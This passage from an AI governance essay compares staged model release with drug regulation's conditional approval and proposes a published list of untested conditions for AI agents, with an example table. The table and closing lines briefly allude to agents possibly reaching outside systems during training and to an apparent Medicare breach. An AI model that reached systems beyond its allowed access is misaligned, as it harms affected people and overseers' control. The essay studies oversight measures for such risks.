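A developer that holds back a dangerous model also prevents the harm only until a competitor releases something similar, whereas a drug regulator can keep a dangerous drug off the market for as long as it likes.

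Staged release could borrow two features of conditional approval. The drug company must answer a stated question, and in the European Union its permission lapses after a year unless regulators renew it. An AI developer could commit to widening access only after maintainers have fixed, say, 80% of the severe flaws its model found, with an outside body confirming the figure. At present, developers usually decide for themselves when to widen access. Williams and Scurrell complain that when companies released, suspended and rereleased powerful models in mid-2026, no independent evaluator could contest their decisions.

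The history of accelerated approval shows that deadlines need enforcement. Some drug companies have been slow to finish awkward studies, and an AI developer earning money from a limited release may be just as slow.

### A list of what nobody has tested

European drug companies must list missing information about a medicine's safety in its risk management plan. Balendran and colleagues similarly recommend that the documentation for a medical AI system state which groups of patients it has not been tested on. Developers of general-purpose models already publish reports that describe intended uses and limitations, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the practice is uneven and that most organisations do not systematically list possible misuses.

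For an AI agent, such a list might look like this:

| What nobody has tested | How the developer will find out | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that last more than two days | 200 trials by March | Stop every task after two days |
| Use by children under 13 | A supervised study with parents' consent | Adult accounts only |
| Whether agents reached outside systems during training | A search of all training logs | No internet access during training |

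The last column matters most because it sets a limit on use for each acknowledged gap in knowledge. The list would also help outside evaluators decide what to test first.

One good objection is that an attacker could use the list to find weak points, for example if it revealed that nobody had tested the safeguards in a particular language. The developer could give such entries only to a regulator and publish the rest. Another good objection is that the list could become endless, since nobody has tested a general-purpose model on most of the things people will ask it to do. Drug companies face a milder version of this problem and concentrate on patients who are likely to take the medicine. AI developers could likewise start with uses they expect or already see in their logs, and with gaps that could hide severe harm.

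Such a list could have included an entry about unexamined training logs, which could have prompted OpenAI to search them in June instead of August, though it would not have predicted the Medicare breach.
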